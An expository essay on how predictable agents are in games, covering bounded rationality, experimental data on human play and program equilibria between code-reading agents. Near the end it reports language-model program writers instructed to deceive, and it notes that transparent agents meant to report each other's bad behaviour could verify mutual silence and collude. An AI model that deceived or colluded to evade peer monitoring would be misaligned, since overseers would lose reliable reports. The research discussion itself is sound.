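Reflective oracles let agents reason about each other as if they had unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops this assumption. Standard decision theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows the answer to every mathematical question that bears on its choice. The paper gives an example in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. An agent that doesn't randomise can take a safe option that gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky option that gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent knows it will choose, the other is better.

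Their theory describes how an agent should learn from a long series of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a certain reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
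- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short, in total, of what it promised.

In the example, one hypothesis always recommends the safe option and promises a reward of 0.5. It is always right, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.5 in all but finitely many rounds, and by the first requirement the agent's average reward must reach 0.5. Since the risky option gives a reward of 0, the agent has to take the safe one almost every time. An observer can predict this without knowing anything else about the program.

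#### Betting on digits of pi

The same requirements determine how the agent treats numbers that are fixed but too hard for it to calculate. Suppose that in round t it can take either a known amount or the value of the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. A logically omniscient agent would know the digit, but an agent with limited time can't work out such distant digits, which appear to be 0 and 1 equally often.

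A hypothesis might always recommend the digit and promise 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, it can't choose test rounds in which they are unusually low, so the average reward in the tests is about 0.5. This is more than the hypothesis promised, so the agent has to stop rejecting it. The same is true of any promise below 0.5. The agent therefore learns to take the digit when the known amount is less than 0.5, and the known amount when it is more.

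The agent values a pseudorandom lottery at its average payoff, as it would a coin toss. An observer with a faster computer could calculate the pseudorandom digit and know what the lottery will pay, but an observer who can't can still predict which option the agent will usually take.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, up to the balance of the account. The agent follows the highest bidder, charges it its bid, and credits it with the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money, but small regular allowances let it eventually bid again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same amount isn't enough. The agent therefore can't generally include an exact copy of itself among its hypotheses.

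#### Two such agents in a game

When two of these agents play each other, their rationality rules out very few long-run patterns of play. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about how often each combination of actions can occur in the long run. Almost any set of frequencies is possible if it gives each player more on average than that player could guarantee by always taking the same action. Each player also gets at least that guaranteed amount in the long run.

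In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so two such agents may learn to cooperate almost every time and get about 3 each. This differs from the usual folk theorem because each agent tries to maximise only its reward in the current round. Such cooperation is possible because an agent learns only about the actions it takes. Suppose Ann defects in some rounds to test the hypothesis that defecting will earn her 4. If Bob happens to defect in the same rounds, she gets only 1 each time and has good reason to reject the hypothesis.

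The theorem allows even more outcomes in Matching Pennies. A player who always shows the same side could lose every round, so even a long-run pattern in which Row wins 90% of the time is possible. An observer who knows only the payoffs and that both agents meet the requirements can't predict the action in the first game or the average result in the second. The observer could predict both if strictly rational players played an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

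### Agents that also predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues apply Bayesian prediction to agents that are uncertain about their own future actions. Such an agent considers hypotheses about a whole universe that includes itself, so its own actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do. It chooses as evidential decision theory recommends.

This changes the forecast for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will make the same choice as her with probability m, whichever she chooses. With the payoffs used earlier, she expects 3m from cooperating and m + 4(1 − m) = 4 − 3m from defecting, so cooperating is better if m is more than two thirds. An observer can therefore expect two copies of the same program to cooperate if they know they are copies. To predict Ann's choice, an observer has to know both the payoffs and how likely she thinks Bob is to make the same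 choice as her.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if these agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their play approaches what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent's strategy is close to a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to the others'. It need not be a Nash equilibrium, as the two cooperating copies show.

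The Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to the reflective oracle, is designed to supply the grain of truth. It is an idealised predictor that can make consistent forecasts about universes in which other agents use the same predictor. It gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Two similar agents take less space to describe than two different ones, so an agent using this predictor initially leans towards expecting others to resemble it.

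## How well people's choices in games can be predicted

Strictly rational agents can be called hard to predict only in comparison with other agents, most obviously people, whose choices in games economists have recorded in many experiments. People are harder to predict than strictly rational agents in some games and easier in others.

### Dominant actions and quantal response

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a strictly rational player who chooses independently always defects, but people often cooperate. In 1995 David Sally reviewed several decades of experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games and found an average cooperation rate of about 47%. An observer who always predicted defection would have been wrong almost half the time.

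Some of the error in predicting people's choices comes from not knowing what they want. Experimenters pay participants in money, but a participant who also wants the other player to do well may not have a dominant action. A strictly rational agent with the same unknown preferences would be just as hard to predict.

People also make mistakes, and they make more of them when mistakes cost little. Economists describe this with quantal response, which is a smoothed best response fitted to data. If a player has two actions, A and B, with expected utilities EU(A) and EU(B), the usual formula for the probability of choosing A is

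p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η[EU(A) − EU(B)])).

The number η measures how sharply the player responds to differences in expected utility. If η is 0, the player chooses either action with equal probability, and as η grows, the player comes closer to a strict best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, defecting always earns Ann 1 more than cooperating, so she defects 73% of the time if η is 1 and 95% if η is 3. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey used this idea to define an equilibrium in which players respond noisily and correctly anticipate how noisy the others are.

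### The beauty contest

The beauty contest involves a longer chain of reasoning. Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average guess wins. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* points out that nobody should guess above 66, because even if everyone guessed 100, two thirds of the average would be less than 67. If all the players know this, nobody should guess above 44, and if they all know that too, nobody should guess above 30. Each step removes a third of the remaining range, until only 0 is left. An observer who knew that rationality was common knowledge could therefore predict every guess exactly.

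Level-k models assume that people take only a few of these steps. A level-0 player guesses without thinking about the others, so level-0 guesses average about 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses 33. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had students in Bonn play the game. Their first guesses averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22, and nobody guessed 0. When the same groups repeated the game after seeing the results, their guesses fell towards 0. In 1997 the economist Richard Thaler ran a contest for readers of the *Financial Times*, who had more time to think. Their guesses averaged about 19, and the winning guess was 13.

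Skill at a different game doesn't seem to help much. Christoph Bühren and Björn Frank analysed the guesses of more than 6,000 chess players and found that grandmasters guessed much like everybody else, even when they played only against people of similar strength.

A group of players with common knowledge of rationality is therefore easier to forecast than a group of students. But a strictly rational player who joined Nagel's students and knew how they guessed would have chosen about 24, since two thirds of 37 is just over 24. A forecast of 0 would have been wrong for this player too, because the best guess depends on the player's beliefs about the others.

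People who stop reasoning after one or two steps may be unable to go further, or they may expect the others to stop early. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2026), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, ran experiments to separate these explanations and found evidence for both. In some treatments, limited ability held back a large share of the participants, and a significant share also took account of their opponents' incentive to think hard. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* reports that at least 60% of participants departed from common belief in rationality in ways that limited ability doesn't explain. An observer therefore can't assume that someone who reasons a certain number of steps in one game will reason the same number against different opponents.

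### First moves in 2,416 games

Most experiments cover only a few games, so a model may fit them well and fail elsewhere. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, tested the leading models on a much wider range. They generated 1,208 games at random, each with two players, two actions per player, and whole-number payoffs from 1 to 50. Counting each game once from each player's side gives 2,416. They left out games with no equilibrium in pure strategies, such as Matching Pennies, and limited the number of games with a dominant action, which would otherwise have made up most of the set.

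In December 2023, 4,673 people in the United States each played 20 of these games online, making 93,460 choices in total. They played each game once, faced a new opponent every time, and saw no results until the end, so they could not learn from experience. They then earned a cent per point from one randomly chosen game.

Each model predicted what share of players would choose each action in games that the researchers had not used to fit it. The researchers also trained a neural network, a flexible program that learns patterns from data, to make the same predictions directly from the payoffs. They scored the other models on "completeness", where random guessing gets 0% and the neural network gets 100%.

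| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level-1 reasoning, quantal response and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level-2 reasoning and risk aversion, with noise that varies by game | 96% |
| As above, but the level of reasoning also varies by game | 97% |

The models forecast the share of players who make each choice, not what each individual chooses, so a score of 82% doesn't mean that the model predicted 82% of choices correctly.

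An observer who assumed that people were in equilibrium would have missed most of the regularity in their choices, even though every game had an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Assuming instead that people thought one step ahead, disliked risk and made mistakes would have captured most of it.

The two best models let the amount of noise depend on the payoffs. The researchers then looked for features of the games that explained this noise and combined them into an index of complexity. A game tends to be more complex if finding the equilibrium takes more steps of reasoning, or if the player's two options are hard to compare because each is better in some respects. In more complex games, a given difference in expected utility had less effect on people's choices, so the share of players choosing each option stayed closer to 50%.

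Zhu and colleagues tested the index on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants, who said how sure they were that they had made their best choice. People took longer over the more complex games and felt less sure of their choices, but the correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24. The researchers again found the reduced effect of expected utility.

Complexity makes a person's action harder to predict, although the share of a group that chooses each action may still be predictable. It would not make a strictly rational agent with enough time to calculate harder to predict.

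### Opponents who may reason further

Level-k models assume that players expect their opponents to take fewer steps of reasoning than they do. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022) investigated what happens when players think an opponent is rational but can't follow the opponent's reasoning, in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* They compared two games with payoffs in dollars. Each participant played Ann, and another student had already played Bob. In the first game, Bob does best by choosing A whatever Ann does.

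| | Bob plays A | Bob plays B | Bob plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays a** | 0, 6 | 12, 3 | 11, 4 |
| **Ann plays b** | 5, 15 | 13, 8 | 0, 13 |
| **Ann plays c** | 12, 10 | 8, 9 | 0, 9 |

If Ann believes that Bob is rational, she expects A, plays c and gets $12. In the second game, Bob has no dominant action.

| | Bob plays A | Bob plays B | Bob plays C | Bob plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
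| **Ann plays a** | 0, 12 | 12, 14 | 13, 12 | 11, 8 |
| **Ann plays b** | 4, 0 | 14, 0 | 0, 16 | 6, 4 |
| **Ann plays c** | 10, 16 | 0, 5 | 11, 0 | 12, 0 |
| **Ann plays d** | 13, 7 | 8, 11 | 6, 10 | 0, 12 |

Each of Bob's actions is a best response to one of Ann's, so knowing that he is rational doesn't rule any of them out. Level-k reasoning can still narrow down his choice. If Bob looks only at his own payoffs, C stands out because it has the highest average payoff. Ann's best response to C is a, Bob's best response to a is B, Ann's best response to B is b, and Bob's best response to b is C. However many steps of this reasoning Bob takes, he plays B or C. Ann can then get at least $12 by playing a, and she expects more if she chooses well.

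A player who reasons in steps should therefore value the second game more than the first. But suppose Ann can't follow Bob's reasoning and thinks he is equally likely to take any of his four actions. Her best action is still a, but it is worth only $9 on average, so she prefers the first game.

In 2020, 235 students at the University of Toronto chose actions in both games and then decided between playing each game and taking various sums for certain. In the first game, they chose c, the best response to a rational Bob, 76% of the time. The main analysis covers 343 cases in which participants chose c. In 55% of them, the participant valued the first game at least as highly as the second. The share was 64% among those who valued the first game at about $12, a valuation that suggests they were sure Bob was rational.

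Two more games tested whether participants simply preferred smaller games or games with a pure-strategy equilibrium. After these checks, about half the choices still went against the level-k prediction. A 2021 draft by Halevy and colleagues opens with a quotation from a participant who complained of "back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum".

It is less clear that these participants thought their opponent was cleverer than they were. Each participant considered two possible opponents, an undergraduate and a PhD student in economics, and about 72% ranked the games the same way against both. In the 2021 draft, Halevy and colleagues said they had expected people who struggled to predict Bob to find the first game even more attractive when he was a PhD student. Instead, those people found it less attractive relative to the second game.

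Many of these players were fairly easy to predict. In the second game, 71% of the 343 choices were action a, the best option for a player who treats all of Bob's actions as equally likely and for many players who reason in steps. An observer could therefore predict the action without knowing how the player reached it.

### Centipede games in the laboratory

In centipede games, backward induction predicts that the first player will stop at once. McKelvey and Palfrey tested this in 1992 with students who played for cash. In the four-move version, the 281 games ended as follows:

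| Where the game ended | First player gets | Second player gets | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player stops at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 | 7% |
| Second player stops at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 | 36% |
| First player stops at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 | 37% |
| Second player stops at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 | 15% |
| Nobody stops | $6.40 | $1.60 | 5% |

When McKelvey and Palfrey multiplied the payoffs by four, 15% of first players stopped at the first move. In a six-move version, fewer than 1% did. Across all three versions, only 37 of 662 games ended at the first move.

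Predictions based on backward induction would have been wrong in more than nine games out of ten. Even an observer who had seen the results in the table and always guessed the most common ending would have been right in only 37% of games. Players with common knowledge of rationality are much easier to predict here than people are.

But continuing was a sensible choice for most of these students. About 38% of the second players who reached move 2 stopped there, so a first player who continued at move 1 and stopped at move 3 would have averaged about $1.06, compared with $0.40 for stopping at move 1. A strictly rational player who knew these frequencies would also have continued.

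The last move is harder to explain this way. About a quarter of the second players who reached it let the game continue, and got $1.60 instead of $3.20. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain the results by assuming that about one player in twenty was generous and always continued, that others imitated these players early in the game, and that people sometimes made mistakes.

Experiments with expert chess players in the centipede game have produced conflicting results. In 2009 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that 69% of the chess players they tested stopped at the first move, including every grandmaster. Two years later, Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff reported that world-class chess players almost never did, although many of them reasoned backwards correctly in a different game. Skill at looking ahead is therefore not enough to predict what someone will do in a centipede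 game.

### Games of pure conflict

In Matching Pennies, no one can predict the choices of an opponent who randomises at the equilibrium odds better than chance. People who try to randomise usually leave patterns. In 1987 Barry O'Neill had 25 pairs of students play a zero-sum card game 105 times. One side won about 41% of the rounds, very close to the 40% expected at equilibrium. Three years later, James Brown and Robert Rosenthal re-examined the data and found that many players' choices depended on earlier rounds.

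People trying to play randomly often switch between options too frequently, because long runs don't look random. In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that searched for patterns in its opponents' play at Matching Pennies. It won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds, slightly more than the 50% it would have averaged against a fair coin.

People can be far easier to predict when the payoffs are lopsided. In 2001 Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt described a one-shot game of Matching Pennies in which winning paid 80 cents and losing paid 40. About half of the row players chose the top row. When Goeree and Holt raised the row player's prize for winning with that row to $3.20, 96% chose it. Under the indifference condition, the row player should still have chosen it half the time, because the column player's payoffs had not changed.

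A strictly rational player would not necessarily have been harder to predict in this experiment. The column players chose the side where the row player could win $3.20 about 16% of the time. At that rate, the top row paid an average of about 85 cents and the bottom row about 74 cents. A strictly rational row player who knew this would have chosen the top row every time. The 50% forecast applies only if both players use their equilibrium strategies.

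#### Tennis and penalty kicks

Professional athletes have more practice and stronger incentives to hide their next move. In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders studied serves in ten important tennis matches. A server who mixes between left and right in equilibrium should win equally often with both. Walker and Wooders divided the serves into 40 groups by server and side of the court, and found a statistically significant difference in win rates in only one group, when chance alone would produce about two. However, the servers switched between left and right too often for their choices to be independent, so a receiver who noticed could have gained a slight advantage.

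Moderate departures from equilibrium can be hard to detect in small samples of serves. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders later examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's winning rates matched the theory closely and women's somewhat less closely. Higher-ranked players came closer to equilibrium.

Penalty kicks in football give similar results. In 2002 Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose found that 459 kicks from the French and Italian leagues were consistent with equilibrium. The following year Palacios-Huerta published a study of 1,417 kicks, which he sorted by whether the ball went to the side that comes naturally to the kicker. These were the kicker's chances of scoring:

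| | Goalkeeper goes to the natural side | Goalkeeper goes to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick to the natural side** | 70% | 93% |
| **Kick to the other side** | 95% | 58% |

From the unrounded figures, the indifference condition gives a 61.5% chance that the kicker chooses the natural side and a 58.0% chance that the goalkeeper does. The observed frequencies were 60.0% and 57.7%. Palacios-Huerta found no sign that players' choices depended on their earlier ones. An observer could therefore forecast the odds almost perfectly from the scoring chances, but the best guess for any one kick would be wrong about 40% of the time.

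Skill at playing close to equilibrium in a familiar game may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. In 2010 Levitt, List and David Reiley reported that professional footballers and poker players played no closer to equilibrium than students did in simple laboratory games.

An equilibrium player is therefore harder to predict in Matching Pennies than an ordinary person, and about as hard as a good penalty taker. But strict rationality alone doesn't make a player this hard to predict. The short-sighted players who used fictitious play were strictly rational, yet Row's moves came in longer and longer runs. An observer who looked for patterns, as Hagelbarger's machine did, would probably have found Row easier to predict than a person trying to act at random.

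## Artificial agents whose code can be read or run

An observer who wants to predict a person's choices in a game has to rely on payoffs, past choices and guesses about what the person believes. If the player is a computer program, the observer may also be able to read its code, or copy it and run the copy as often as necessary. This can make the program predictable even when payoffs and past play are not enough.

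### What a copy can reveal

A program that uses no randomness gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. A predictor who has its exact code, its input and enough time can therefore predict its choice with certainty. If the program uses pseudorandom numbers, the predictor also needs the seed, the starting number from which the program computes them.

Private randomness limits what someone can learn about an agent from a copy of it. Suppose Bob sends a robot to play Rock Paper Scissors for him. He could roll a die at home to choose among three robots that each always make the same move, or he could send one robot that rolls a die during the game. Either way, each move has a one-third chance of being played. But someone who examines the robot before the game will learn its move if Bob rolled the die at home, and only the chance of each move if the robot rolls during the game.

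A program can act randomly even if its author is bad at doing so. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024) describes a language model that could not play Rock Paper Scissors at the equilibrium odds by naming its moves. When asked to choose in code, it wrote a short program that called a random-number generator.

Running a copy can also give a wrong prediction if the copy gets different input from the original. The original might receive an instruction that the predictor doesn't know about, or be able to tell a test from the real game. An owner might also hand over fake code, or change the code after sharing it, as Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. If the program also simulates the predictor, the two can end up in the endless chain of copies described earlier.

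### Paying to simulate another player

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. They assume that a simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do, including the result of any random choice, and that the simulated player can't react to being simulated.

A trust game shows the effect. Its payoffs come from a follow-up paper, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*. Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000 to invest. If the robot cooperates, she and Bob split a $40,000 profit, but if it defects, it steals her money.

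| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob would do better to defect if Alice trusted him, so she walks out and both get 0.

Now suppose Alice can simulate the robot for 2. If Bob always sent a cooperative robot, she would save the 2 and trust it without checking, and Bob would then do better to send one that defects. So in equilibrium both randomise. Let d be the probability that the robot defects. Alice expects 20(1 − d) − 100d from trusting blindly. If she simulates, and trusts only if the robot will cooperate, she expects 20(1 − d) − 2. These are equal when d is 0.02. Bob gets 20 from cooperating whether or not Alice checks. Defecting gets him 100 if she doesn't check and 0 if she does, so he is indifferent between the two when she trusts blindly one time in five.

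Alice now gets 17.6 on average and Bob gets 20. An observer who expects this equilibrium can be 98% sure that the robot will cooperate. If simulation cost 0.5 instead of 2, the robot would defect only 0.5% of the time, but Alice would still simulate four times in five, because how often she simulates depends on Bob's payoffs. The equilibrium in which Alice walks out still exists, so simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

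Kovařík and colleagues study games where trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both players would gain if one of them could openly commit to an action. They prove that if the other player can simulate that player using few enough resources, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both in every such game, apart from some with tied payoffs.

### Simulations that reveal only the odds

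The follow-up paper assumes that the robot can have private randomness, so a simulation reveals only the probability of each action. In the trust game above, this removes the benefit of simulation entirely.

Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. If he instead sent one that cooperates 99% of the time, Alice would still trust it after simulating it. Trusting a robot that cooperates with probability p is worth 20p − 100(1 − p) to her, which is positive when p is above 5/6, or about 83%. The cost of simulating doesn't affect this decision because she has already paid it. Bob can therefore lower p to 5/6, where trusting is worth nothing to her. But then she can't recover the 2 she spent on simulating, so she has no reason to simulate. Without simulation, the only equilibrium outcome is again that she walks out.

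Kovařík and colleagues extend this negative result to every game in which the robot sees Alice's action before choosing its own, provided the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both players.

#### Partial trust

Learning the odds can help if Alice has a cautious alternative. For example, she might be able to trust the robot partially, say by keeping her money somewhere safer with higher taxes, without the robot being able to tell.

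| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Full trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Partial trust** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bob can no longer lower p to 5/6. Full trust is worth 120p − 100 to Alice and partial trust is worth 35p − 25. These are equal when p is 75/85, or about 88%, and below that she prefers partial trust. Her switch would cut Bob's expected payoff from about 29 to about 12, so he stops at 88%. A robot with these odds is worth about 5.9 to Alice, which is more than she pays for the simulation.

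In equilibrium, Bob sends this robot 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without checking. On average, she gets about 3.4 and Bob gets about 17.2, while both get 0 if she walks out. The robot cooperates in about 81% of games, so it is harder to predict than it was when a simulation revealed its exact action.

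#### Coordination and privacy

Learning the odds can also help when players must agree on a project as well as trust each other, because a simulation may show which project the robot will choose.

In other games, both players benefit when the exact action stays hidden. Suppose Alice and Bob can start a business that earns each of them 100, after which Bob protects the savings with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess would send Alice to jail, so she doesn't try. If she could easily simulate Bob's exact choice, she would learn the password and steal the money. Bob would foresee this and refuse to start the business, and both would be worse off. If the simulation revealed only the odds, Alice would learn just that every password was equally likely, so the business would be safe. Kovařík and colleagues construct similar games in which learning the odds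 leads to better equilibria for both players but learning the exact action doesn't.

There is probably no simple test for whether simulation will help, because deciding whether learning the odds creates an equilibrium better for both players is NP-hard in general. The questions about equilibria that Conitzer and Sandholm studied are also NP-hard.

### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz considered games in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's code and then chooses an action. In a program equilibrium, neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

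In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann and Bob can both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call this program CliqueBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 3 each. If Ann submitted anything else, Bob's program would defect and she would get at most 1. The programs can't get stuck in an endless loop, because they compare texts and never run each other. But CliqueBot is fragile, because it defects even against a program that differs from it only in the name of one variable.

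Ann and Bob are both strictly rational, since each submits a best response to the other's program. Defecting is the dominant action when they choose independently, but here Bob's action depends on Ann's code. If she submitted a program that defects, his program would read different code.

When agents can read or run each other's code, the game is harder to predict from payoffs alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, submitting programs that always defect is still an equilibrium, but mutual cooperation can be one too. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), program equilibria can produce the same range of payoffs as the folk theorem allows in repeated games. An observer who could have predicted mutual defection in the ordinary one-shot game may therefore need to see the code.

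#### Cooperation by proof

In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues described programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell later studied a version called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches every proof of up to k characters and cooperates if one shows that the opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects.

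When DUPOC plays a copy of itself, it seems to need a proof that its copy will find a proof that it will find a proof, and so on. That would suggest that both defect. In fact they cooperate if k is large enough. The argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

1. Let X be the statement that DUPOC cooperates with its copy.
2. If X has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC will find it and cooperate, which makes X true.
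3. This follows from DUPOC's code, so the proof system can prove it.
4. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that some proof of X is short enough for DUPOC to find.
5. Both copies find such a proof and cooperate.

The programs avoid the endless loop because they never run each other, and each search stops after a fixed number of characters. DUPOC also can't be exploited as long as the proof system proves only true statements, because DUPOC then never finds a proof that a defector will cooperate.

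Having both programs' code doesn't always make the result easy to predict. CUPOD reverses DUPOC's rule: it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. How the two play against each other was still an open problem in 2022. Both programs always stop, so in principle an observer could run them. But they have to search for proofs among all possible texts, and 50 symbols can form about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, far too many to search.

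Duclaux and colleagues used symmetry to solve the problem for one proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns DUPOC into CUPOD and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates.

#### Simulation with random stopping

We may be unable to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but we can still run one. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that simulates its opponent without looping forever. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the result. Oesterheld calls it the ε-grounded Fair Bot in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

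When two of these programs meet and ε is 0.05, each may start a chain of simulations in which every program has a 5% chance of cooperating without running another. A chain has 20 programs on average, and fewer than 1% of chains have more than 100. When the last program cooperates, the one that ran it copies that action, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty, although nobody can predict how long the calculation will take.

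If Ann submits a program that always defects, Bob's program still cooperates 5% of the time. She gets 4 in those cases and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.15. She would have got 3 by submitting the Fair Bot. For these payoffs, the Fair Bots are an equilibrium as long as ε is at most two thirds. This matches the repeated game, in which cooperation could last if the chance of another round was at least one third. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* explains, in discussing Oesterheld's result, that each further simulation corresponds to a further round.

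The method can fail with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation may start two more. When ε is 0.05, the average number of simulations grows by a factor of 1.9 at each step, so the calculation may never end.

Oesterheld also shows that his program and a program that searches for proofs cooperate with each other. Designers therefore don't have to agree on a method in advance, which CliqueBot requires.

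### Language models as program writers

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models can predict what a program will do by reading its code. They used 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to say whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers had replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones.

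The models did worse on programs that used randomness, perhaps partly because such a program can cooperate throughout one run and defect in the next. The researchers found the correct answers by running the programs, so a predictor that could also run them would have made no mistakes on the programs without randomness.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each ten-round match, each copy could see the opponent's last program and write a new one. In the first match, the programs often inspected the opponent's code during play. Later programs did this much less and relied more on the opponent's moves, although the copies kept adapting to the code they had seen between matches. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and often resembled tit for tat.

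The researchers gave each writer one of three goals: maximise payoffs, do so without deception, or use deception where it helped. They calculated which type of writer would spread in a population where successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a game about collecting coins, the type that simply maximised payoffs always took over. The researchers describe these results as approximate program equilibria, but the calculation compares only three types of writer, so it doesn't rule out that another program would have done better.

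### When it pays to be predictable

Bob gains in the trust game if Alice can predict his robot, so he has a reason to publish its code or pay part of the cost of simulating it. In a zero-sum game, the ability to simulate can help only the simulator. If Row can learn Col's exact move in Matching Pennies at a cost of less than 1 unit of payoff, she simulates him every time and wins. Col then has a reason to make his code hard to analyse. If a simulation reveals only the odds, he can safely publish code that tosses a fair coin.

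Being predictable can also help a player and hurt the predictor. Suppose somebody pays Ann a small amount to simulate Bob's program in Chicken, so that she always does. Bob can submit a program that goes straight. Ann sees this and swerves, so he gets 4 and she gets 1 plus the small payment. Her ability to predict him removes the equilibrium in which she goes straight and he swerves. But Bob gains only because Ann responds to what she learns. If both submit programs that go straight whatever they read, they crash.

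Simulation can even overturn a forecast based on dominance. Kovařík and colleagues give this example:

| | Col plays left | Col plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for Col whatever Row does, so Row plays down and gets 2. If Row can simulate Col with no deduction from her payoff, there is a second equilibrium in which she always does so. Col then plays right, because he expects her to predict this and play up, which gives him 2 instead of 1. Row gets only 1, even though simulating him was optional.

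Publishing information about a program builds trust only if that information would change whenever the program's behaviour did. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without the other side noticing, the pure program equilibria lead to the same actions as the pure equilibria of the original game. If a program is tested only on a fixed set of inputs, its owner can change what it does on all other inputs without being noticed.

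Designers may sometimes want agents to be less transparent to each other. Some methods for making AI systems safe rely on one agent reporting another's bad behaviour. If each agent could verify that the other would stay silent, both might stay silent. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency led to more cooperation. Among agents meant to report each other, more cooperation would mean more collusion.

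### Machines that follow repeating sequences

In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) consider machines with limited memory and no private randomness. Before the game starts, each machine commits to an endless sequence of moves that eventually repeats. A more powerful machine can use a longer repeating pattern. At first, Li and Deng require every machine to use the longest pattern it can.

Suppose a win in Matching Pennies is worth 1 and a loss 0. Row repeats a pattern of two moves and Col a pattern of three:

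| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row** | heads | tails | heads | tails | heads | tails |
| **Col** | heads | tails | tails | heads | tails | tails |
| **Winner** | Row | Row | Col | Col | Col | Row |

After six rounds the whole sequence repeats. By then each move in Row's pattern has met each move in Col's exactly once, so the results are the same as if both had randomised independently. Row could win two thirds of the rounds by always showing tails, but she can't match Col every time, because his pattern is longer than hers. With patterns of 100 and 101 moves, each close to half heads, neither player could raise their share of wins by more than about half a percentage point.

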